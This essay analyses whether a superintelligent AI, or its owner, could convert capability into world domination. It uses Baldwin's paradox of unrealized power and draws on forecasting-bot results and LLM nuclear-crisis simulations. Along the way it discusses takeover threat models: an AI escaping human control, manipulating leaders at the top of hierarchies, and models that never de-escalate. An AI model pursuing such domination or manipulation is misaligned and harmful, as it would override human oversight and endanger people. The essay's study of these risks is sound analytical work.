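# Would a decisive superintelligent advantage escape the paradox of unrealized power?

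## Unrealized power, superintelligence and decisive advantage

States and armies with far greater resources than their opponents often fail to get what they want. The United States lost in Vietnam to a much poorer enemy. Arab oil producers defied it with an embargo in 1973, and Israel, a tiny country, had a large influence on its foreign policy. The political scientist David Baldwin, in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), thought scholars, journalists and statesmen had remarked on such cases so often that the pattern deserved a name, and he proposed "the paradox of unrealized power".

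Some writers on artificial intelligence expect that whoever first holds an AI far beyond human ability could dominate everyone else. The paradox of unrealized power might not apply to such an actor. Here, "the leader" means that holder, whether it is a state, a firm, a small group or the AI itself, and "the target" means whoever the leader tries to influence, defeat or govern. The disagreement is over whether the leader would get its way or fail as many strong actors have.

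### Two explanations of the paradox

Baldwin treated power as a kind of causation. A has power over B when A gets B to do something that B would not otherwise do. A claim about power therefore means little until it specifies the power's scope (what A can get others to do) and domain (which others). Money, weapons, information and allies are power resources, which A could use to influence others. Conversion is turning these resources into actual influence. The paradox of unrealized power appears when people predict influence from an actor's resources and that influence does not follow.

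One explanation is that the actor failed to convert its resources into power because it lacked skill or will, or was unlucky. Baldwin summarizes this view as "He had the cards but played them poorly." His examples of such diagnoses are that the Arabs had tanks but did not know how to use them, and that the Americans had bombs but lacked the will to use them.

The other explanation is that the prediction was mistaken, because the analyst counted the actor's resources without asking what they could be used for and against whom. When North Korea seized the *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship, in 1968, the United States had planes loaded with nuclear weapons. These helped to deter a nuclear attack but may have been useless for getting a ship back on short notice. On this view, the actor may have used its resources well and still failed because they were the wrong kind for the task, like a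 player who "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker".

Baldwin preferred the second explanation, for two reasons. First, analysts who blame skill and will can always attribute A's failure to inept or weak-willed leaders, however badly they misjudged A's resources. He imagined an analyst who cannot understand how a country with so many two-headed goats and so much smog could have lost World War III, and who concludes that its leaders must have lacked commitment. Second, talk of skill draws attention to A, when much of the answer lies with B. If A threatens to beat B and B does not comply, an analyst focused on skill looks for a mistake in how A made the threat, and may miss that B is a masochist, so the threat could never have worked.

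The second explanation is open to a version of Baldwin's own complaint. An analyst who names the relevant scope and domain only after the event can explain any failure by saying that the actor's resources suited a different contest. Baldwin's remedy was to specify who is trying to get whom to do what before estimating anyone's power, and the same applies to forecasts about AI.

### Fungibility

The second explanation depends on fungibility, an idea that Baldwin borrowed from economics. A resource is fungible to the extent that it works for many purposes, as money does. The owner of an oil field can easily sell it and buy a factory, but the owner of a nuclear deterrent can't exchange it for the leadership of the Third World, because politics has no currency. In the abstract of *Power Analysis and World Politics*, Baldwin described this lack of a common measure as a real-world constraint that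 analysts must live with, more than a problem of method for them to solve.

He thought some resources were more specialized than others. Money, time, information and a reputation for making credible threats or promises are fairly versatile, he wrote, while hula hoops and asses' jawbones are not. But no political resource is nearly as versatile as money, and some do harm in the wrong setting. In his examples, a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters with nuclear attack would be sure to lose, and having nuclear weapons hinders a state that wants one of its citizens elected Secretary-General of the United Nations. He also wrote that preparing for the military domination of the world may make it hard to win hearts and minds.

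Baldwin supported his claim of low fungibility with only a handful of cases: Vietnam, the oil embargo and Thomas Schelling's demonstrations that a small change of context can turn an asset into a liability. He offered low fungibility as a working assumption for the coming decade, which analysts should revise as evidence of fungibility turned up. But he insisted that the burden of proof falls on those who claim that a resource works nearly everywhere, and many people make that sort of claim about advanced AI.

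### Superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, distinguish artificial general intelligence (AGI) from superintelligence. AGI would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would be far more capable than AGI, perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. As of October 2026, they still call superintelligence only a theoretical possibility.

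Definitions of superintelligence vary. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a survey of expert positions, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues report that some expect a system better than the brightest human minds in every domain, while others expect one that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. The difference is large for a leader who wants to rule the world, because that leader would face all of humanity's minds at once. A common definition between these two is an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, but that definition doesn't specify how the AI would fare against everyone together.

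The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes the definition as technological and other advantages sufficient "to achieve complete world domination". Bostrom linked the term to what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

The usual account of how a leader would reach that position begins with AI that does AI research. In what Amadori and colleagues call the "dominance doctrine", once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, the best systems improve fastest, so even a small lead grows until nobody can close it. The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons and defences that easily disarm everyone else. The size of the lead depends heavily on how fast AI improves. Pimpale argues in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic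 Advantage* that if an AI went from human level to far beyond it in hours or weeks, the first project to do so would have no close rivals. He expects the present kind of AI to take months or years, during which several projects might advance together and remain close in capability.

### Sufficient by definition

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as one sufficient for world domination, so a leader who had it would succeed by definition if it tried to dominate the world. If a leader tried and failed, it never had a decisive strategic advantage. A careless writer could therefore protect a bad forecast by denying, after the failure, that the leader had the advantage, much as Baldwin's analyst of two-headed goats protected a bad estimate by blaming the leaders.

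The definition still follows Baldwin's rule better than most talk of power does, because it states a scope (complete domination) and a domain (the world). The EA Forum reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the notion is relative to the agent's situation, so a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. That makes the advantage a relation between the leader's means and everyone else's, which is how Baldwin thought of power in general. It also means that nobody can identify a decisive advantage from the leader's means alone, such as the quality of its AI or the number of its data centres.

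The definition still leaves two gaps. The first is that a leader could have the advantage and dominate nobody, because Bostrom separated having it from being willing to use it. Pimpale's historical parallel is the early Cold War, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and some of its senior officers favoured a preventive war. Eisenhower refused, saying "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." Whether that monopoly was decisive is also disputed, and was never tested. In a 2014 online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7*, one reader thought the United States could have dominated the world with it. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have overrun the rest of Europe.

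The second gap is that "domination" covers aims of very different difficulty. Pimpale narrows it to the ability, with plausible political will, to halt every rival's development of stronger technology while continuing one's own. Mateusz thinks the racing advocates, who want the United States to build such an AI before China does, have the larger aim of imposing American values on other countries for the long run, at an acceptable moral cost. A leader could meet Pimpale's test and still fall far short of that aim. Mateusz also notes that an AI might be able to wreck civilization but not to arrange the world reliably in one side's favour.

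The question is whether superior AI would confer a decisive advantage, and for which aims. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) treat this as an assumption that holds only if superintelligence arrives like the atomic bomb, as a single development that shifts the balance at once, and undermines a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly. If AI instead spread gradually through economies, as industrial technology did, the leading country would not necessarily gain that advantage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists among its open questions what a decisive advantage would look like and what level of intelligence it would take.

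### The optimists' argument

Optimists, in this debate, are optimistic about the leader's reach. Many of them dread the result, and those who expect a superintelligence to escape human control and destroy humanity mostly agree with the dominance doctrine about how much it could do. Assembled from several writers, their case against the paradox has this form:

1. Most failures of actors with superior resources come from four shortages: of good judgment, of local knowledge, of persuasive ability and of people to do the work.
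2. A sufficiently superior AI would supply all four.
3. Nothing else stands between superior resources and the outcomes their owner wants.
4. So a leader with such an AI would get those outcomes, world domination included.

Bostrom's list of "superpowers" gives the second premise much of its content. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, names among them strategizing to reach distant goals against opposition, social manipulation, hacking, and research into new technology. Strategizing would make up for the shortage of judgment, and social manipulation for the shortage of persuasion. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that in a government or company with a strong hierarchy, an AI need only influence the people at the top, because they influence everyone below. On manpower, the optimists can cite Rendall and colleagues' observation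 that AIs that copy themselves could come to outnumber humans. It is least clear that a superintelligence would have the fourth resource, local knowledge. Hacking can collect what people have put on a network, but much of what a governor needs to know about a village is not on one.

The evidence most often cited for the third premise is the Spanish conquest of Mexico and Peru. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares a country that alone held superintelligence to the Conquistadors, and its rivals to the Aztecs. In Grace's discussion, one reader stressed that a few hundred men conquered an empire, and that it happened twice. Others replied that the Spaniards had seized or killed the opposing leaders, brought diseases to which they themselves were immune, and gathered large numbers of local rebels. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, answered years later that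 an AI would also have local allies, and might work behind one side in a human war.

His answer is fair, but two successes can't show that nothing else ever stands in the way. Mateusz cites Vietnam, Afghanistan, Iraq and North Sentinel as counterexamples. North Sentinel is an island in the Bay of Bengal where at most a few hundred people with stone-age tools have repelled every attempt at contact. It is weak evidence, as Mateusz half concedes, because no industrial state has had much to gain there. Afghanistan and Iraq are better evidence. American forces quickly drove out both governments but could not make their preferred order last. This illustrates Baldwin's point about scope, because the same army in the same places achieved one aim and not the other.

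The argument also has a logical weakness, because its first premise covers only *most* failures, which leaves some with other causes, while its third premise allows no other causes. An optimist could instead conclude that a leader with superior AI would fail much less often. That may well be true, but domination requires success against every target able to resist. With ten such targets and a 90% chance of success against each, the chance of succeeding against all ten is about 35% if the outcomes are independent. They would not be fully independent, since the same AI works on all of them, and that helps the optimist's case. But domination still depends more on the hardest target than on the average one.

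### The sceptics' replies

Sceptics mostly attack the third premise, and they name four obstacles that would survive the end of the shortages.

Resolve is a target's willingness to accept losses rather than give in. A leader who can predict the target's behaviour exactly may predict that it will go on fighting.

Legitimacy is people's belief that an authority has the right to be obeyed. Rulers who lack it must constantly watch and coerce their subjects. Intelligence and power are different things, and being cleverer than the ruled probably does not create legitimacy.

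Rivals can copy or steal the technology (diffusion), arm and ally against the leader (balancing), attack before the leader is ready, or retaliate afterwards. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that AGI is unlikely to free any state from vulnerability to nuclear attack. A state without AGI that can still destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's drones, and if its missiles become unreliable it can try smuggling bombs instead. Fearon's argument concerns AGI, so someone could accept it and still believe that a much stronger system would give a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues suggest that human speculation about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas pondering how humans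 could defeat them. But gorillas could not have known that they would lose, so the comparison also weakens any confident claim that a superintelligence would succeed.

The last obstacle is friction, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz's word for the accidents, delays and confusion that separate a plan from its execution. The criticisms Pimpale collects include that a new superweapon may need large amounts of power and slow physical experiments, that an army may struggle to absorb it, and that it may not work when first used in the field.

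### Which explanation does AI address?

Superior AI is most clearly relevant to Baldwin's first explanation. If strong actors fail because they misread the situation or use their resources badly, a much better planner should fail less. But better planning addresses only part of this explanation, because Baldwin's bad card player may lack will as well as skill. A timid government would remain timid even with a brilliant adviser, though an AI acting for itself might not hesitate.

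It is harder to say whether AI addresses the second explanation. Baldwin counted skill as one more resource, with its own scope and domain. On that reading, superintelligence is like a very strong bridge hand, which may be of little use in other card games. Superintelligence could even be a liability in some situations, if people distrust an adviser because it is so persuasive, or if rivals strike early because they fear what the leader is about to have.

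The optimist can answer that intelligence is an unusual resource because it helps its owner work out which resources a situation calls for and acquire them. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation, a much broader advantage than any one weapon. Baldwin also put information near the top of his ranking. A clever enough A would notice that B is a masochist and stop threatening to beat him. If B wants or fears something else that A can supply, A can use its intelligence to gain power over him. If he does not, then by Baldwin's reasoning A never had potential power over B in that matter, whatever the quality of its AI.

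## Misjudgment: how far better prediction and planning reach

Of the four shortages in the optimists' argument, greater intelligence most obviously relieves poor judgment. Governments misread their opponents, overlook better plans and cling to comfortable beliefs, and so waste power resources. A superintelligence should make such mistakes less often. It is less clear how much a leader would gain, because some of what defeats strong actors may be impossible for any forecaster to predict.

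### What better judgment would change

Much of the evidence on AI judgment comes from forecasting bots, which use large language models (LLMs) to read news and data and estimate the probability of an event. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the bot maker Preseen attributes the bots' advantage to speed. Human forecasters often rely on judgment because the full analysis would take too long, while a bot can do it. The forecaster thinks an LLM can do in half an hour what would take a person a week. To answer two different questions, Preseen's bot read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's election board and watched Vatican newsletters for the pope's travel plans.

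Speed also lets a planner compare more options. To choose between plans, a leader needs conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if the leader takes a given action. If ten yes-or-no factors affect the outcome, there are 1,024 combinations to consider. Nobody would ask human forecasters to work through them all, but Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that having an AI do it only raises the bill somewhat.

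Bias is harder to judge. Developers can give a bot only the information that was available before some past event, have it forecast the event, change its instructions and try again. A general can't be retested on a past campaign this way, because he remembers how it went. The method is less reliable if the model learned the outcome in training, because it can't just pretend not to know it. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research on the subject, cites an experiment in which models told to feign ignorance did far better than models that really were ignorant. Bots can also have biases of their own, such as relying too heavily on current betting market odds.

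Better judgment would help the leader partly by keeping it from attempting things it could not achieve. Suppose that in 1965 a perfect forecaster had told the American government that it could not hold South Vietnam at any level of spending and casualties it was willing to accept. Heeding the forecast would have spared the United States a war, but it would not have secured South Vietnam. In Baldwin's terms, the forecast would have corrected an overestimate of American power without adding any power. A leader with excellent judgment might therefore have a much better record than past great powers and still not get what it wanted.

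### AI against human forecasters

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The cup is a seasonal contest on Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, hundreds of entrants forecast such things as the price of Brent crude and whether a hantavirus outbreak would infect people who had not been on a certain ship. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning bot. However, the human entrants were not necessarily the best forecasters in the world, and the result of a contest with hundreds of entrants depends on luck as well as skill.

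Metaculus runs a more controlled comparison called FutureEval. In the spring 2026 round, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and a team of ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on the other questions and compared their combined forecasts with the professionals' combined forecasts. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

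| Round | Bot team's score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The last row comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, which found the remaining gap far too small to distinguish from chance. The best individual humans still did well, with four of the ten professionals beating every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best bots. This is weak evidence that a leader would not gain much judgment by averaging the opinions of many mediocre AIs.

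The best-known claim that AI matches top human forecasters rests on ForecastBench, a running test that includes questions about data series, such as interest rates, and questions from prediction markets. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record. A system from the company Cassi AI was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. But the institute last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, and to compare them with newer systems it uses a statistical adjustment that it admits becomes less reliable over time.

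Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* attacks the comparison on several grounds. The superforecasters in the 2024 sample worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teams do better than individuals and updating is a large part of forecasting well. The AIs may also be copying market prices. The institute had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the answer, but others have also raised the problem of copying. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) calls a contest between a model and a market circular if the model can look up the market's price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, checked 527 ForecastBench forecasters and found that, after correcting for the number of tests, none had beaten the market price it was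 shown. The superforecasters' median had not beaten it either.

Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market without beating it. The system's explanations show that it relied heavily on market prices, so its forecasts would follow the market even when the market overreacts. On the other side, one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in the exchange's history, but a record chosen for being near the top is weak evidence of skill.

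Bots seem roughly level with professional forecasters, at least on questions that resolve within a few months. That falls far short of the foresight the dominance doctrine needs, but the bots reached this level quickly. The Metaculus review, which covers work up to May 2026, extended the trend in its simplest bots and projected that they would pass the professionals around June 2027. More elaborate bots drew nearly level a year before that, so there is little reason to treat today's parity as a ceiling.

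These contests mostly ask whether an event will happen, but a planner needs to know what would happen if the leader acted. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's 2026 article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to the blog thought AIs were still worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions. The institute is now testing AIs on a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. Governments can't rerun history this way, which makes it hard to learn from bad plans.

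Human and AI forecasters have also done badly at predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that within the year an AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. Astral Codex Ten counts that forecast among a series of underestimates. A leader deciding whether to strike now or wait needs a good forecast of how fast rivals' AI will improve, and the usual methods seem weakest at predicting this.

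### Months and years

Better forecasters can see further ahead, up to a point. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from events that would not 300 days in advance as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days in advance. The superforecasters had no secret information and were no smarter than other bright people. If human skill alone lets people predict equally well five times further ahead, ordinary forecasters were far from the limit of what anyone could know.

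There is very little evidence on AIs over such periods. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months. The resolved ForecastBench questions skew toward the shortest horizons, a limitation noted in Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the bot maker Mantic, thinks humans still have an edge over periods of years, but competent bots are too new for anyone to have checked. Astral Codex Ten found one encouraging result in the research on long forecasts, a 25-year study that included only human forecasters.

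*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) scored AI models on 1,367 real events taken from prediction markets, using forecasts made at several dates before each event was settled. The models were slower than the markets to absorb new information as the outcome drew near. That weakness looks fixable, but the results don't show how a ten-year plan would turn out.

### Diminishing returns to strategy

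The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, argue that superior intelligence helps least with ten-year plans. They distinguish tasks whose output people can judge on its own terms, such as a bridge design or a piece of software, from strategies that can't be judged until their results appear years later. They expect AI to be superb at the first kind of work but only modestly better than people at strategy.

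They reason that forecasting errors grow the further ahead one looks. A sophisticated model is far more accurate than a simple rule at short range, but both get worse further out, until the sophisticated model does no better than the rule and extra intelligence doesn't help. Numerical weather models are excellent for days ahead, but after a few weeks they are less accurate than historical averages. On this view, human affairs are much the same, because they involve many interacting people who are each hard to predict.

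Barak and Edelman also compare Swedish men's average scores on the army's entrance tests across elite occupations, using data from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| CEOs, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
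| CEOs, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| CEOs, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if raw information processing were the key to leading companies and countries, leaders would score in the top 0.1% on cognitive tests, about three standard deviations above average. The average head of a large firm scores in roughly the top fifth, lower than doctors, but earns about three times as much as they do. Barak and Edelman concede that firms might do better if they hired cleverer CEOs, but find it implausible that firms would pay so much and keep choosing wrongly.

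I would put little weight on this table, and not only because it covers one country and one sex.

The scores show who gets leadership jobs but don't measure how well they do them. Boards and voters choose leaders for ambition, charm and connections as well as intelligence, and many of the cleverest people prefer to become doctors. But scores in the table rise with the size of the firm, from 5.8 to 6.7, so the harder leadership jobs seem to go to cleverer people. The scores of Swedish men also span only a few standard deviations, so we can infer almost nothing from them about a mind far outside the human range.

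Two readers made good objections in the comments on the essay. One pointed out that an AI needs only one long-range plan that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such plan exists. The other doubted their division of jobs by how far ahead they plan, because scientists may pursue a programme for decades, while many companies plan only as far as the next quarter and many politicians only as far as the next election.

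A stronger reply is that a leader can pursue a distant goal without a long-range forecast by making corrections along the way. A sailor crossing an ocean can't predict the weather on the day of arrival, but can change course every day. Similarly, an AI with a small edge in each of a thousand short decisions could build up a large advantage over ten years. But later corrections can't undo an irreversible decision, such as a declaration of war.

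Barak and Edelman would answer that the target can correct its course too, since their scenario pits a long-range AI against people who have excellent short-range AIs of their own. That answer works only if the target's AIs are nearly as good as the leader's. If they are much worse, the leader wins most of the small decisions, and the limits of long-range prediction do little to protect the target.

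### The limit from chaos

Barak and Edelman make their point about chaos informally, but physics has an exact version. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a forecaster measures the starting state with an error δ₀, the error after a time t is roughly δ₀e^(λt), where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ. Solving for the time at which that happens gives the prediction horizon:

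T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

The forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision. Errors double every (ln 2)/λ, so measuring a thousand times more precisely adds (ln 1000)/λ to the horizon, or about ten doubling times. If errors doubled every day and a half, that would add 15 days, and a further thousandfold improvement would add another 15. Weather forecasts become no better than random about 15 days ahead, and better instruments extend that limit slowly.

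Nobody has shown that politics follows this model. Barak and Edelman say they don't use the formal definition of chaos, only the idea that small differences can have large effects. To apply the formula to a country, someone would have to decide which quantities describe its state and measure how fast errors in them grow. That rate probably varies enormously. A riot may depend on what happens in an hour, while the number of 40-year-olds in 2050 is already fairly certain. If errors in some political matter doubled once a year, ten doublings would take a decade, and a leader could do a great deal with that much time.

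The formula also assumes that the forecaster has a perfect model and errs only in measuring the starting point. Human analysts have bad models as well as imprecise measurements, so a superintelligence could gain much more from a better understanding of politics than from better measurements. But people, unlike the weather, react to predictions about themselves. A believable forecast of a bank run, for example, can start one.

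### Opponents who toss a coin

An opponent can also be unpredictable on purpose. Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that competent adversaries in war learn to vary what they do, so that no single plan is sure to beat them. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, and Weisiger writes that even a perfect intelligence will lose against it a significant part of the time.

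Suppose a defender has two sites and can guard only one. An attacker always wins at an unguarded site and wins 20% of the time at a guarded one. If the defender always guards the same site, a clever attacker will notice and always win by attacking the other. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, either site the attacker picks has a 50% chance of being guarded, so the attacker's chance of winning is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 20% = 60%. Greater intelligence can't raise that chance, because a coin toss has no pattern to discover.

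The defender has to choose with a coin or something similarly random, because people who try to be random by instinct fall into patterns, and an AI would be good at finding them. If the defender favors one site by even 60 to 40, the attacker's chance rises to 68%.

Intelligence can still help by improving the attacker's weapons or spying. Better weapons might raise the attacker's chance at a guarded site from 20% to 80%, and then it wins 90% of the time if the defender still chooses which site to guard by coin toss. Spying might reveal which site was chosen. If the attacker's spies identify the guarded site correctly four times in five, its chance rises to 84%, and with perfect spying it is 100%. So the example limits only what the leader can achieve by reasoning alone, and the leader's AI would presumably also be designing weapons and breaking into networks. Weisiger answers that an AI has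 no reliable way into systems that have no connection to outside networks. A coin toss in a closed room is almost completely isolated, but the defender must then move troops to the site, and satellites may see them.

It also matters whether the leader can recover from a failure. An attacker with a 60% chance each time has a 99% chance of at least one success in five independent tries. If it must succeed three times in a row, its chance is about 22%. A hacker can usually try again, but a state that tries to destroy another's nuclear weapons probably gets one attempt.

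Weisiger argues that even the German conquest of France in 1940, often remembered as a triumph of planning, was a gamble. The Germans deceived the Allies about where the main attack would come, but if French and British generals had understood sooner and sent forces toward the Ardennes, they might have cut off and encircled the attacking army. He says an AI could perhaps have identified the plan as the best one available, but the plan would still have been risky. He adds that a military AI might have blind spots that a motivated enemy could find. That is plausible for a newly deployed AGI but harder to believe of a mature superintelligence.

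### Language models in simulated crises

Forecasting contests don't include an enemy, but the games in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) do. Payne put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers for 21 games, 329 turns in all. Each turn, the two models in a game assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They moved at the same time, so neither could see what the other was doing. The available actions ran from total surrender to thermonuclear war.

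The models showed real strategic skill, bluffing and reasoning about what their opponents believed, but how well they played depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Claude won every game without a deadline and only a third of its games with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. Each percentage comes from only four to eight games, so the exact figures mean little. Still, the reversal suggests that a leader can't judge an AI's strategic ability in one kind of crisis from its record in another, which is close to Baldwin's view of skill in general.

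No model ever chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure, although both options were available. At most, a losing model reduced its level of violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. If comparing more options is one of AI's advantages, these models made poor use of it. The game may be part of the explanation, because it always produced a winner and a loser, whereas a real government can give way on one issue and be better off for it.

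The experiment also had no human players, so we can't tell from it whether people would have done better. Payne cites an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in which LLMs handled a simulated crisis between the United States and China more aggressively than national security experts did, and were strongly affected by how the researchers framed the scenario. Those models are now old, but the evidence so far gives no reason to assume that forecasting skill and prudence in a crisis will improve together. Even an excellent forecaster may not know how much a target is privately willing to bear before giving in, and a sound plan can fail in execution.

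### Advice that leaders ignore

In 1965 George Ball, the under secretary of state, warned President Johnson that the United States was unlikely to win in Vietnam. Johnson heard him out and sent more troops. A more accurate adviser might also have failed to dissuade him, since Johnson also feared the political damage he would suffer at home if he lost Vietnam.

People do take advice from machines when they have no such stake. The Metaculus review cites an experiment with 991 participants in which an LLM assistant made human forecasts 24–28% more accurate. Bots can also explain their reasoning, which may help persuade a doubtful minister. But the forecaster at Telling the Future suspects that producing accurate forecasts may be easier than working out how to use them, and Astral Codex Ten notes how hard it is to get politicians to take forecasts seriously.

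The problem is worst for the plans where a superintelligence would add the most. Barak and Edelman imagine an AI that recommends a strategy the way a chess engine recommends sacrificing a queen, justified only by an enormous tree of moves and replies that no person can follow. They doubt that a sensible board of directors would obey it blindly. They also note that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, so an AI might be able to explain a brilliant plan in terms its owners could verify. Where it can't, the owners would have to rely on its record. A leader can check an adviser's four-month forecasts within the year, but a record of ten-year strategies would take decades to build.

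A leader could avoid the problem of ignored advice by letting the AI decide, and an AI acting for itself would never face it. But the leader would then have to accept whatever the AI chose, including never backing down if the AI resembled Payne's models.

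## Local knowledge: what a distant intelligence can learn

Even a brilliant planner needs facts about the place it wants to control, and outsiders often get those facts wrong. Officials in a distant capital don't know which road floods in spring, which families are feuding or who has a rifle under the floor. An AI that reads everything on a network could learn a good deal of this. How much depends on why outsiders lack the knowledge.

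### Why outsiders misread places

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning. He wrote that much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows about a half-empty voyage, and a factory manager knows that a machine is idle. Nobody has all of this knowledge, and it goes out of date quickly. A planning board relies on statistics, which lump together goods that differ in location and quality, though a decision may depend on those differences. Hayek wanted the "man on the spot" to decide, using prices to learn about the rest of the economy. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of people use less of it without knowing why it is scarce.

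AI weakens part of this argument. Officials need statistics because they can't read ten million reports, but an AI can. But Hayek also wrote that people's private knowledge is useful only if they make the decisions themselves or actively cooperate with whoever does. The shipper has to be willing to talk. A leader could let him decide and so benefit from what he knows, but it would give up some control over what he does.

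The political scientist James Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), studied what governments leave out of their records. To tax and govern people, states give them surnames, map their land and standardize their measures, which makes a society "legible" to officials. German foresters similarly replaced mixed forest with rows of spruce that were easy to count and sell. The first crop did very well, but the second did badly because the foresters had cleared away undergrowth and dead wood, which were missing from their tables but kept the soil healthy.

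Scott used the Greek word *metis* for the practical knowledge that such schemes ignore. AcaWiki's summary of his book, *Seeing like a state*, describes this knowledge as informal and hard to codify. A superintelligence probably wouldn't repeat the foresters' mistake, since ecologists now understand it. Some *metis* is science that nobody has written down yet. Much of the rest is about particular fields and families, and someone has to visit them to learn it.

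Better information could also make things worse. In a passage quoted by the blog Understanding Society (2010), Scott blames the great planning disasters on a combination of legibility, an ideology of remaking society, an authoritarian state and a population too weak to resist. Legibility gives the state the capacity for large-scale social engineering, so an AI that made a country more legible might increase its owner's power to carry out a bad plan.

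In war, the people who know the facts have reasons to keep quiet. Stathis Kalyvas, in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), calls the difficulty of telling fighters from civilians the "identification problem" and thinks it explains why governments with far more resources than insurgents struggle to defeat them. The CIA estimated that fewer than 1% of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam in 1966–68 made contact with the enemy. In 1965 Peru spent more than $10 million to defeat about a hundred poorly armed guerrillas.

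Kalyvas thinks the best way to identify insurgents is usually to have civilians name them, but civilians weigh the danger of doing so. A villager who informs on a neighbour risks the neighbour's family informing on him to the other side. The risk is small where the other side can't reach him and large where both sides come and go. Kalyvas therefore predicts that people will inform mostly where one side dominates without being in full control, and that neither side will learn anything where control is evenly split. An army short of information can't simply buy more, because it first has to protect the people who would provide it.

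Many of the accusations that do arrive are false. People denounce rivals in love, neighbours who owe them money and members of other tribes. One American in Iraq said that one out of a hundred tips from Iraqi intelligence had worked out.

### What AI adds

Machine translation is the simplest gain. Kalyvas quotes a report about an American soldier in Afghanistan who shared no language with the villagers and tried to guess their sentiments from the firmness of their handshakes. Translation would have let him ask them, though he would still have had to decide whether to believe their answers.

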